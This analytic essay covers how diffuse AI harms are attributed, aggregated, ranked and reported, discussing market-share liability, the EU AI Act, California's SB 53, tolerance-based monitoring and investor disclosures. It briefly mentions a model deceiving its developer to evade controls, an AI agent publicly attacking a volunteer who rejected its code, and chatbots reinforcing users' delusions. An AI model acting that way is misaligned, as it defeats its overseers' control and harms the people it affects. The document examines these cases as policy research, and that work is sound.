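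Climate scientists often want to explain a single event, such as a heatwave. They estimate the probability of an event at least that severe in the actual climate (P₁) and in a simulated climate without human emissions (P₀). Then

fraction of attributable risk = 1 − P₀ / P₁

If emissions raised the yearly probability of an event from 5 to 20 percent, the fraction of attributable risk is 0.75. *Compound coastal marine–terrestrial heatwaves associated with humid-heat stress in Europe* interprets this fraction as the probability that greenhouse gases were a necessary cause, which makes it a probabilistic version of the but-for test. Emissions can also make an event less likely. Of the 185 extreme events in *The global costs of extreme weather that are attributable to climate change*, climate change raised the risk of 154 and lowered the risk of 24.

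The same calculation could apply to a conference that misses its deadline because it has more papers than its reviewers can handle. If AI raised the probability of this from 5 to 20 percent, the fraction would again be 0.75, but that would not mean that AI caused three-quarters of the delay. *The attribution of human health outcomes to climate change* makes a similar point about deaths in a heatwave. The method treats an impact as something that either happens or doesn't, so it is most informative when the impact has a threshold. It would therefore suit a breakdown in peer review better than a slow loss of trust. The result is also very sensitive to the area and period that researchers choose.

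The larger obstacle is estimating P₀. Climate scientists can simulate a world without emissions because they understand the physics fairly well, but nobody has a comparable model of peer review or public opinion. If P₀ could plausibly be anything from 2 to 10 percent, the fraction could range from 0.9 to 0.5.

Climate research has also divided responsibility among producers. *Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors* traces 213 heatwaves to the emissions of 180 large fossil-fuel and cement producers, and finds that 14 of those producers contributed as much as the other 166. Responsibility can be divided this way because a ton of carbon dioxide has the same effect whoever emits it. Dividing AI harms by volume of output may not work, because a million words from one chatbot could do more damage than a million from another.

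### Dividing responsibility by market share

Market-share liability comes from the Supreme Court of California's *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Pregnant women had taken the drug DES to prevent miscarriage, and some of their daughters developed cancer ten or more years later. About 200 companies had made DES from the same formula, and by then the plaintiff could not find out which one had made her mother's pills.

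The court let her sue the makers of a substantial share of the DES sold for this purpose. Each company would pay a part of the damages equal to its market share unless it proved it could not have made the pills. A company with a tenth of the market would pay a tenth of each award, so over many cases it would pay for roughly the damage its own pills had done. A dissenting judge rightly objected that, because the rule is fair only on average, a company might in individual cases have to compensate someone it had probably never injured.

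*Holding AI Accountable* (Lior, 2024) argues that market share liability would suit AI because a few large companies dominate the industry, their systems are similar, and some harms will take years to appear. American courts have seldom applied the rule to anything but the drug DES, mostly reasoning that other products are not interchangeable. *Beyond Market Share Liability* (Rostron, 2004) proposes relaxing the requirement that products be interchangeable and adjusting each company's share of liability for how dangerous its product is.

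The adjustment can make a big difference. Suppose chatbot A has 80 percent of the market and chatbot B has 20 percent, but B misleads its users four times as often. By market share, A is responsible for 1,600 of the 2,000 extra believers and B for 400. After the adjustment, each is responsible for 1,000. Rostron's version seems better for AI because models differ a good deal, for example in how many harmful stereotypes appear in their stories.

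Neither version can establish that AI caused any harm. Rostron accepts that dividing liability doesn't help when it is uncertain what caused an injury, or when people were exposed to many different hazards. Both conditions are normal for diffuse harms. Under the usual standard, a plaintiff must also show that the defendant more likely than not caused her injury, which is hard to do with statistics unless the exposure at least doubles the risk. With a relative risk of 1.05, none of the 42,000 believers would win. Some legal scholars have proposed that a defendant should instead pay a share of the damages equal to the probability that it caused the injury.

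One company made the pills that the plaintiff's mother took, and a defendant's market share estimates the chance that it was that company. When three chatbots together empty a forum, no single one of them caused the harm, so market shares are instead a way to divide joint responsibility. Whether that division is fair is a moral question.

### Putting a number on harm

Before anyone can add harms up, each one needs a size. Beckers and colleagues measure it against a default, the level of well-being that a person can reasonably expect. If an act caused the actual outcome instead of some alternative, then

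harm = the default or the alternative, whichever is lower, minus the actual outcome

Harm can't be negative, and if there were several alternatives, it is measured against the one that gives the largest figure. In one example, a diner owes $100 at a restaurant where a 20 percent tip is customary, but she has only $5 for the tip. If she leaves all $5, she hasn't harmed the waiter, because she could not have given him more. If she leaves $1, the harm is $4. If she had $30 to spare, she would do no harm by leaving the customary $20, although $30 would be better for him.

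The amount of harm counted depends on which causal test the definition uses. Suppose half of all untreated patients die of a disease, while a treatment cures 80 percent of patients and kills the other 20 percent. Under a but-for test that compares treatment with no treatment, the treatment harms 10 percent of patients, because half of those it kills would have died anyway. Beckers and colleagues count all 20 percent as harmed, because the treatment killed them.

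It depends even more on the default. Suppose a drug keeps a patient stable at half of full health, while surgery would cure her completely but has a 10 percent risk of killing her. If the default is full health, the drug does 0.5 units of harm and surgery an expected 0.1. If she has grown used to life on the drug and the default is half of full health, the drug does no harm and surgery an expected 0.05. Lowering the default this way makes sense for one patient's choice but is risky for slow social harms. If readers get used to a web full of padded pages and the default falls with their expectations, the calculated harm drops to zero even though the pages are still as padded as before.

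### Total, worst-off or weighted

Beckers and colleagues doubt that adding up everyone's harm is always the right way to measure the total. Adding up harms this way means assuming that one unit of harm to one person is equivalent to one unit to another, and it leaves out who is harmed. If a policy does one unit of harm to each of 1,000 people in a population of 100,000, most people would think it worse if all 1,000 were poor African Americans than if they were chosen at random.

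Suppose a government can fix only one of two faulty systems. The first wrongly accuses ten people of fraud, and each spends 1,000 hours clearing their name. The second delays a million people by one minute each. The table compares the two systems under three rules. One rule adds up the hours lost, another counts only the largest individual loss, and the third gives extra weight to large losses by raising each person's loss to the power of 1.1 before adding.

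| Rule | Ten accusations | A million delays | Which is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 10,000 hours | 16,667 hours | Delays |
| Worst-off person | 1,000 hours | 1 minute | Accusations |
| Inequality-weighted | 19,953 points | 11,067 points | Accusations |

The total is the most sensitive to errors in estimating the tiny loss. If the delay were 30 seconds, the total would fall to 8,333 hours and the accusations would count as the greater harm. The worst-off rule avoids this problem by ignoring how many people are affected, so it would give the same answer if the delays affected everyone on Earth. It would also treat one person's loss of 1,001 hours as worse than a thousand people's losses of 1,000 hours each.

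The weighted rule is a compromise, but someone has to choose the power. In this example, the accusations rank as worse than the delays with any power above about 1.05. With a power of 1.1, the delays would rank as worse again if they affected more than about 1.8 million people. No measurement can show which power is correct, so anyone who publishes a weighted total should also report how the ranking changes with other powers.

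Beckers and colleagues suggest keeping the sum but adding a penalty when the average harm to some group is much higher than the average for everyone. If the ten accused people belonged to such a group, any penalty above 6,667 hours would make the accusations the worse harm. Somebody has to list the protected groups in advance, though, and wouldn't think to include borrowers who shop online after midnight. If every option harms some listed group, the penalties cancel out and only the sum matters.

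Beckers and colleagues also consider adjusting probabilities to match how people react to risk, which is more dangerous for diffuse harms. In their example, driverless cars that travel at the speed limit have one more fatal accident per two million trips than slower ones, yet people prefer the faster cars. Treating that small risk as zero explains the preference, but it also leaves 50 statistical deaths per 100 million trips out of the total. They say that policymakers must weigh how people actually judge risks against how they should judge them.

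### Ranking harms without measuring them

All these rules need a number for each person's loss, which incident databases rarely contain. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) instead uses an ordinal scale, which puts things in order without specifying how far apart they are. It draws on 816 annotations of incidents in the AIAAIC repository, each of which records a type of harm and a group that suffered it.

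They then ranked nine groups by how serious it is when AI harms them, from artists and other content creators at 1 to the general public at 9, the most serious. For each type of harm, they drew a curve showing the share of annotations that fall on groups up to each rank, and used the area under it as the score. They based this method on the Gini index, a measure of inequality in something such as income. Political and economic harms scored highest, at 0.85, and financial and business harms lowest, at 0.51.

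The score is simpler than it looks, because the area works out as

score = (average rank − 0.5) / number of groups

A score of 0.85 means that the average annotation concerned a group ranked about 8.2 out of 9. The score therefore measures average rank rather than inequality or concentration, the terms Vei and colleagues use to describe it. It would be 0.94 if every annotation in a category concerned the general public and 0.06 if every one concerned artists, although the harm is equally concentrated in both cases. Averaging the ranks also treats the steps between groups as equal, which an ordinal scale was supposed to avoid.

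A bigger weakness is that severity depends on which group was harmed, not on what happened to it. An artist's death would get rank 1, while a mild annoyance to the public would get rank 9. Vei and colleagues say the method would also work with severity ratings such as those in the MIT tracker. Using such ratings would fix this problem if they were reliable.

Making up to five random swaps between neighboring ranks barely changed the order of the categories. But when any ranking of the groups was allowed, the score for political and economic harms ranged from 0.13 to 0.86. This category therefore comes first mostly because the public and the government were ranked at the top. That ranking is a reasonable value judgment, but the incidents do not provide evidence for it.

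### Harms that belong to nobody's total

Any sum over persons leaves out non-distributive harms. If each member of the closed forum now gets better answers from a chatbot, the total loss, the largest individual loss and the weighted sum are all zero. *AI Harmonics* has a label for the general public, but it only determines the rank of an annotation and doesn't measure what the public has lost.

If society is added to the sum as an extra person, whoever chooses the weight for its losses can decide the result. A million small delays will always outweigh those losses if they count the same as anyone else's, and avoiding this by counting them a million times as much builds the answer into the weight.

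Another option is to record shared goods in a separate ledger, each in its own units, such as the share of planted errors that a journal's reviewers catch or the number of public, corrected answers about new software. Assessors could then report that a chatbot saved its users two million hours and that the public archive of answers stopped growing, without converting one into the other, which keeps the loss visible. But someone has to decide which goods to include, and people who dislike change could nominate any custom they want to protect. The same harm may also be counted twice, since worse peer review eventually harms patients, whose harms are already in the individual total. And when one ledger improves while the other gets worse, officials still have to weigh them, perhaps without explaining how.

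Economists often put a price on such goods by asking people what they would pay to restore them, as they do for environmental damage. If a million people would each pay $3 a year to bring back a public archive of answers, the archive is worth $3 million a year to them, a figure officials can compare with other costs and benefits. But the answers depend on income. A lawyer might offer $500 for a court that checks its citations, while a tenant facing eviction might offer only $20 because she can't spare more, although she needs the court at least as much. People may also offer little because they haven't noticed the loss, and some refuse to put a price on a fair trial at all.

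Philosophers who, like Charles Taylor, think some goods are irreducibly social have a deeper objection, which is that adding up what individuals would pay assumes a shared good is worth only what it is worth to each of them separately. A normative individualist would accept that assumption but could still object to the survey, because people not yet born will depend on the same courts and archives and can't say what they would pay.

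The ledger is better for recording harm because it doesn't require a price that nobody can defend. A survey of what people would pay is more useful when officials have to set a budget, as long as they treat the result as a rough guide and check how much of it comes from the richest respondents.

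## Reporting duties, thresholds and disclosure

Officials can track shared goods only if somebody measures them. The companies that run AI systems hold much of the data and have little reason to publish bad news, so lawmakers in Europe and the United States have begun to require reports. Most of these requirements apply after an event, such as a death or the theft of a model, and they rarely cover harms without an identifiable victim.

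### What the EU AI Act makes reportable

Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit and policing, to report serious incidents to national authorities. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights.

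Discrimination against a group can be reported only as a breach of rights. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) limits this category to breaches that interfere significantly with people's rights on a large scale. Its examples include a hiring system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender and a credit-scoring system that excludes people from certain neighborhoods. These are collective harms in Smuha's sense, because the provider could in principle list everyone the system turned away. A lender that excluded people who shop online after midnight might have nothing to report, since discrimination law doesn't protect that group.

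The Act also has a category called "widespread infringement", for breaches of EU law that harm the collective interests of people in several member states. The Commission gives the functioning of democratic institutions as an example of such an interest. But a provider has to report a widespread infringement under Article 73 only if it is also a serious incident, so the category does not add a fifth outcome to that definition. It only shortens the reporting deadline from 15 days to two.

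Slow harms are hard to report under the draft for two further reasons. The draft describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in how a system performs, such as a misclassification or a sharp drop in accuracy, but a chatbot that draws programmers away from Stack Overflow by answering their questions well is working as intended. The harm must also be one that would not, or probably would not, have happened without the incident. If three chatbots together draw users away from a forum, each provider can argue that the other two would have caused the same harm without its chatbot.

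In practice, the duty has not started. The AI Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed the rules that define high-risk systems. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the rules will apply from December 2, 2027, to uses such as hiring and law enforcement, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. As of July 2026, the Commission had not published its final guidance on incidents.

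### Models, catastrophes and platforms

The National Law Review notes that the amendment did not delay the duties of companies that make the largest general-purpose models, such as those behind popular chatbots. These companies must assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Act defines these risks to include foreseeable negative effects on "the society as a whole", a definition that *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) quotes and adopts. An explanatory passage in the Act adds bias that endangers communities and disinformation that threatens democratic values.

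This wording comes close to Smuha's idea of societal harm, but it governs what a company has to consider in advance. Afterwards, the company again has to report only serious incidents. A developer might therefore have to consider whether its model could damage public debate, yet have no incident to report if the damage occurred gradually and broke no law.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) points out that some of the law's thresholds are high. One is met only if a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys over $1 billion of property. The theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) counts only if it leads to harm such as death or injury. The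 main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, which is reportable even if nobody gets hurt.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, builds on California's SB 53 and gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Both laws are aimed at catastrophes, so a model that slightly misled a million people would not trigger either one.

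Under the EU's Digital Services Act, platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must regularly assess the risks that their services pose to fundamental rights, public debate, elections and public health, among other things, and then reduce them. This duty applies even if no incident has occurred and nobody can name a victim.

Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium) says in *Collective Societal Risks* (2026) that the Digital Services Act's weakness is enforcement, because the Act has no enforceable threshold for the gradual erosion of democracy or of people's thinking when nothing illegal has happened. A platform can describe such a risk in its yearly assessment and say it has taken measures, and a regulator would struggle to show that the measures were too weak.

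The table applies these laws to the three cases from the beginning.

| Case | AI Act: serious incident? | SB 53 or RAISE: safety incident? | Digital Services Act: risk assessment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures that leave women out of science and engineering | No | No | Possibly, by a large platform that spreads them |
| AI text across the web | No | No | Possibly, by a large search engine |
| Overloaded peer review | No | No | No, because journals and preprint servers are too small |

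So none of the three would be reportable as an incident. But if an employer's software used a similar stereotype to reject women who applied for engineering jobs, the software's provider would have to report that from December 2027. The duty to report would arise from the lost job opportunities rather than from the stereotype.

### Eight criteria and ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues wanted to know whether rules of this kind catch the incidents they are meant to catch. They developed a framework of their own for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response, drawing on AI laws and on older rules for epidemics, finance and nuclear accidents. From 27 possible criteria they settled on eight, which an assessor applies in order:

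1. Was AI a cause of the incident?
2. Does an existing rule exclude it, as some rules exclude military uses?
3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights get out, or did its developer lose control of it? If so, the incident escalates at once.
4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents? If so, the assessor treats them as one.
5. Has harm occurred in a recognized category, and has it reached level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic)?
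6. Has it spread across borders, so that containing it takes several countries?
7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

They then applied these steps to ten documented incidents, of which five escalated: a cyber-espionage campaign that used Anthropic's coding tool, a wave of sexualized deepfakes from the chatbot Grok, psychological harm to chatbot users, a Russian influence campaign, and a network of websites that planted Russian disinformation where AI developers would collect it as training data.

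Two incidents led only to an alert. In one, security researchers found an exposed database belonging to Moltbook, a platform for AI agents. In the other, an AI agent publicly attacked a volunteer who had rejected its code.

The framework excluded the last three cases for different reasons. Nobody had confirmed that AI played a part in an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. Military targeting systems fell under existing exclusions. In the case where OpenAI allegedly failed to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting, AI could have helped to detect the danger but had not caused it.

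The deepfakes and the psychological harm are the most relevant here because each consisted of many small events. At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. A single image might rate 2 or 3 for severity, so an assessor who rated each image separately would not have escalated any of them. The fourth criterion let the assessors consider all the images together.

Even then, both incidents scored 3 on the severity scale in several categories but did not reach 4 in any. The scale had no good description of distress, emotional dependence or loss of dignity. It also had no way to combine moderate harms of different kinds, so one level-4 harm would escalate an incident but level-3 harms in five categories would not.

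It is therefore odd that Gomez and colleagues also say both incidents escalated at the severity step. That makes sense only if the assessors judged the overall harm by something other than the scale's written descriptions. They were probably right to do so, but it means they identified the two incidents more through their own judgment than through the criteria.

Adding up the levels would not fix the scale, because a level 3 privacy harm may not be as bad as a level 3 health harm. A framework could instead count level 3 in three categories as level 4. That rule would be easy to apply, but the choice of three categories would need to be justified, and a single act could reach level 4 just because the categories overlap.

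The test has other limits. Ten incidents are too few to show how often the framework would fail, and other assessors might have judged them differently. The researchers ran the incidents through their own framework, not through the AI Act or SB 53, so their criticisms of those laws come mostly from reading them. Because nearly all the incidents were well known and alarming, the test can't show how many trivial ones the framework would escalate.

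### Four patterns that hide harm

Gomez and colleagues identify four patterns in the design of current rules that lead to under-detection. One is that most rules require a report only after harm is confirmed. International health rules, by contrast, require a country to report even a single case of smallpox. Few AI rules require reporting that early, and the delay matters for gradual harms too. For example, a rule triggered only once bad papers appear would miss the early warning that reviewers' workload could give.

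The rules also assess incidents one at a time. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is a better model because it makes financial firms combine related computer failures that have the same root cause. Suppose a bank must report any failure that affects 100,000 customers, and a faulty update causes twelve failures that each affect 10,000 different customers. No single failure reaches the threshold, but the bank has to report them because together they affect 120,000 customers.

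Grouping works less well when small harms come from many sources. Grok's images all came from one company's product, but AI text on the web comes from many models and millions of users, and no single fault connects it. Grouping also helps only if assessors judge the cluster as a whole instead of adding up individual scores that each round to zero.

Some thresholds are also impossible to test in practice. A developer cannot tell whether its system has breached an obligation that protects fundamental rights until somebody lists those obligations and describes what a breach of each would look like in the developer's data. SB 53's numerical thresholds are clear, but so high that they would exclude a data breach that caused documented psychological harm among 10,000 people. DORA's thresholds fall between these two and include more than 10 percent of users or 100,000 clients affected, a duration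 of more than 24 hours, and a cost of more than €100,000.

The last pattern matters most for harms without an identifiable victim. The rules are written for events, but a standing condition has no beginning or end. If chatbots are always causing psychological harm in every country, the criterion about spreading across borders is always met. Either the harm triggers constant alerts, which people learn to ignore, or it never counts as an incident.

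### Tolerances instead of incidents

For standing conditions, Gomez and colleagues propose "tolerance-based monitoring". Some card fraud happens every day, and a regulator would learn little from a report on each stolen card. Financial firms instead compare their fraud losses with a baseline and raise an alert when losses exceed an agreed tolerance. The Bank of England similarly requires firms to decide in advance how much disruption to an important service would be intolerable.

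Suppose (the numbers are invented) that regulators agree on how to recognize a conversation in which a chatbot reinforces a delusion, and that one company normally has 50 of these per 100,000 conversations. Regulators might require a report whenever the rate stays above 60 per 100,000 for two weeks. If the company has 100 million conversations a day, about 50,000 of these would normally occur daily, and the company would have to explain a sudden rise but not report each conversation.

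This would require agreed categories, continuous measurement and a choice of tolerances, in that order. Banks could compare their losses only after the international Basel II rules had standardized the types of event they recorded. AI developers have no such standard, which is one reason OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures can't be compared. The figures are also easy to misread. OpenAI's 0.07 percent covers signs of psychosis or mania, but Gomez and colleagues describe it as including suicidal thoughts too.

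Baselines are a harder problem. Measurement usually starts after a product is already popular, so the first baseline includes any harm it is already causing. If the company in the example compared each month only with the previous one, a rise of 2 percent a month would never reach the 20 percent threshold, although the rate would double in about three years. Gomez and colleagues also suggest reporting sustained increases and rates above a fixed level, which would catch a slow rise.

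A harm that was bad from the start and stayed equally bad would show no change from its baseline. Only a fixed limit, like the Bank of England's, can catch it, and regulators can't work out where to set that limit from a baseline. They would have to decide how many reinforced delusions are acceptable in return for whatever good the chatbot does. Making that decision openly is uncomfortable, but without a public limit each developer makes it privately.

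Applying a tolerance also requires someone who holds the data to check it. A developer could easily track how often its image generator draws women as engineers, and a journal could track its reviewers' workload, but nobody holds the data on the whole web. Intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors uncovered the Russian influence operations in the ten incidents, and Gomez and colleagues conclude that even perfect data sharing among AI developers would not have revealed them.

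### What companies tell their investors

Companies with securities registered in the United States must already disclose any "material" risk, including risks from AI. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Some economists and lawyers argue that this requirement is enough, because harm to other people eventually costs the company money through lawsuits, fines or lost customers.

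*Whose Risks Count?* tests that argument. The researchers collected 9,001 incidents from the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor, and 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or deployed the systems involved. AI models then sorted the incidents and the relevant passages of the filings into the same 24 types of risk. On samples of 100, the models' labels agreed closely with a human's. The researchers had filings from both before and after 1,901 of the incidents, so they could check whether the company had ever mentioned that type of risk.

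Companies had not disclosed the type of risk involved in half of the incidents in the study. They disclosed it for 67 percent of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2 percent of what the study calls social system harms, which are damage to the information environment, disinformation and surveillance, and the concentration of power. The filings covered none of the 65 incidents that damaged the information environment. Companies also missed a larger share of the incidents that harmed groups (53 percent) or society (78 percent) than of those that harmed an individual or an organization (41 percent).

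Alphabet's filings did not cover a change to Google's search algorithms that cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 percent. They did mention the type of risk involved in another incident that month, when Google's chatbot told a student to die.

According to the study, a harm gets into the filings when somebody can make the company pay for it. People can sue over discrimination or a breach of privacy, but hardly anyone has a claim when disinformation harms the public at large. Two checks make it unlikely that the gap arose by chance. When the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents, 29 percent of social system harms were of a type the company had already disclosed, compared with 1 percent in the actual data. The gap also appears within single companies. Alphabet had previously disclosed the risk type of 66 percent of its system failures and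 of none of its social system harms.

Representational harms fit the explanation less well. Companies missed 85 percent of them before 2024 but only 3 percent since. A woman would struggle to sue over an image generator that draws engineers as men, and it isn't clear that such lawsuits have become easier. Companies may have begun to fear bad publicity or new regulation after ChatGPT came out. The study can't separate these possibilities.

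The improvement may also be smaller than it looks. If a company warns in a filing that its AI might produce biased content, that warning covers every later incident of the same type, however serious. Almost half of the valid matches rely on a general sentence about the company's AI. Only 1 percent of the 1,901 incidents led a company to revise its filing to mention the particular product or harm. The 67 percent therefore shows how often companies had warned about a kind of problem, and companies do not have to report in their filings how many people it affected.

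The study has other limitations. It recorded what companies disclosed but not what the incidents cost them, so some companies may have left out social harms that were expensive. It covers only 169 social system harms, all of which someone had noticed and reported. It also excludes private companies, including OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet.

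The study considers two remedies. Companies could have to disclose risks to other people even when those risks cost the company nothing, an approach called double materiality. Or public authorities could fine companies for the harms, with fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover under the Digital Services Act, but a regulator can fine a company only for breaking a rule. Disclosure sometimes changes behavior, and injuries at US mines fell after operators had to report their safety records in financial filings. But mine operators can count injuries, while a company that had to disclose its effect on public debate would first need a way to measure it.

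### Complaints without a personal injury

Lawsuits usually need a plaintiff who was personally injured, and Smuha describes three obstacles to relying on such people. In the knowledge gap problem, people don't notice that an AI system has harmed them or can't prove it. In the threshold problem, each person loses too little to make a case worthwhile. In the egocentrism problem, people may accept a harmful practice because they benefit from it, and their consent can also undermine a case that someone else brings for them. The programmers who left Stack Overflow for ChatGPT are an example, since most had no complaint about the answers they got.

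Environmental lawyers have faced all three obstacles. Someone who lives downwind of a factory may not know what is in the air, may suffer too little to sue, or may work at the factory. EU environmental law therefore does not rely only on injured people to sue, and Smuha proposes copying three of its mechanisms for AI.

Before using AI in its decisions, a public authority would have to publish an assessment of the effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and let anyone comment on it. An independent agency would collect information about AI's effects on society, as the European Environment Agency does for the environment. Members of the public would have the right to get information, to take part in decisions, and to go to court if an authority ignored the rules, without having to show personal harm.

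In the earlier benefits office example, a resident who had never claimed a benefit could challenge the purchase of the AI system if the office had skipped the assessment. That would largely solve the threshold and egocentrism problems. It would help less with harms to the web or to peer review, where no public authority makes a decision to challenge. Smuha says only that lawmakers should explore extending these rights to private companies.

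The monitoring agency looks more useful for those cases, if it can find good indicators. She admits that the rule of law is harder to measure than an oil spill and suggests breaking it down into parts, as existing indices do. But national indices barely register small changes, so the agency would do better to check random samples of court filings or re-decide closed benefit cases.

Smuha criticized the first draft of the AI Act, which gave citizens no right to complain. The final Act lets anyone with grounds to suspect a breach complain to a national authority. This addresses part of her criticism, but it doesn't help when nobody has broken the Act.

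American states' AI policies mostly impose duties on agencies without giving people matching rights. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 49 AI policy documents from 19 states and draws on interviews with nine members of North Carolina's AI council. North Carolina tells its agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but the same document says that it creates no enforceable right, so a resident who never received a notice could not use it to demand one.

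Kommerskollegium is most concerned with harms that occur without a breach anyone could complain about. It argues that many lawful choices, such as how a platform ranks products or which videos it recommends, can together change how a population thinks and behaves. EU law has dealt with a similar problem in regulating chemicals. Early rules covered one substance at a time, and lawmakers later added a broader system because people are exposed to many chemicals at once.

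Another problem is that one regulator checks products and another supervises platforms, but none has a clear mandate to oversee long-term effects on society. The AI Omnibus helps a little. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the EU's AI Office will supervise AI systems inside the largest platforms and search engines, working with the officials who enforce the Digital Services Act.

Kommerskollegium wants regulators to spell out how the Digital Services Act applies to influence on behavior, and to get better access to data, without proposing new laws. This seems sensible, since the act already covers risks to society and mainly lacks measures and thresholds. But the evidence of harm is weaker than Kommerskollegium's analysis suggests. The best-known experiments it cites on algorithms and behavior are Facebook studies from 2012 and 2014, which predate today's chatbots, and the agency acknowledges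 that researchers still disagree about how large effects such as filter bubbles are.

### The case against wider duties

The most practical objection to wider reporting duties is that they would be vague. A company can count deaths, but it may not know what to count as "harm to the information environment". If it faces a large fine for failing to report, it will probably report everything. One reason the Commission gives for reading the AI Act narrowly is that authorities might otherwise receive many reports that need no action. They would have to sort through these to find the serious ones, as the editors of Organization Science have to read many weak manuscripts to find the good ones.

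Cost is another objection, and it has already influenced the law. The EU adopted the AI Omnibus partly to reduce paperwork, and extended some simplified requirements to companies with fewer than 750 employees. Large developers could afford continuous monitoring more easily than small ones, so a duty that applied to everyone might strengthen the companies that critics already consider too powerful. Monitoring also reduces users' privacy, because a company has to analyze their private conversations for signs of mental illness in order to track delusions or emotional dependence.

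The most serious objection concerns free speech, because most of what people call epistemic pollution is legal. A government that decides when the information environment is too polluted has to judge which lawful speech is the pollution. Kommerskollegium acknowledges this concern, but its examples show how easily the judgment can become political. Its examples of a filter bubble include a platform that mainly shows people claims that EU digital regulation holds back innovation. As a possible "large-scale reality distortion", it mentions stories that portray the EU as falling behind in technology. Many people sincerely hold those opinions, and some may be right. Kommerskollegium objects to the one-sided selection rather than to any single article, but an official would still have to decide what a balanced selection looks like.

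A duty to measure content is less dangerous than a duty to remove it. A law could require platforms to publish how much of their content is AI-generated, or to let independent researchers sample what users see, without asking anyone to decide which opinions are healthy. Random samples of court filings and counts of manuscripts per reviewer raise even fewer such problems. Some danger remains, because officials choose what to measure and will be under pressure to bring down any worrying number they publish.
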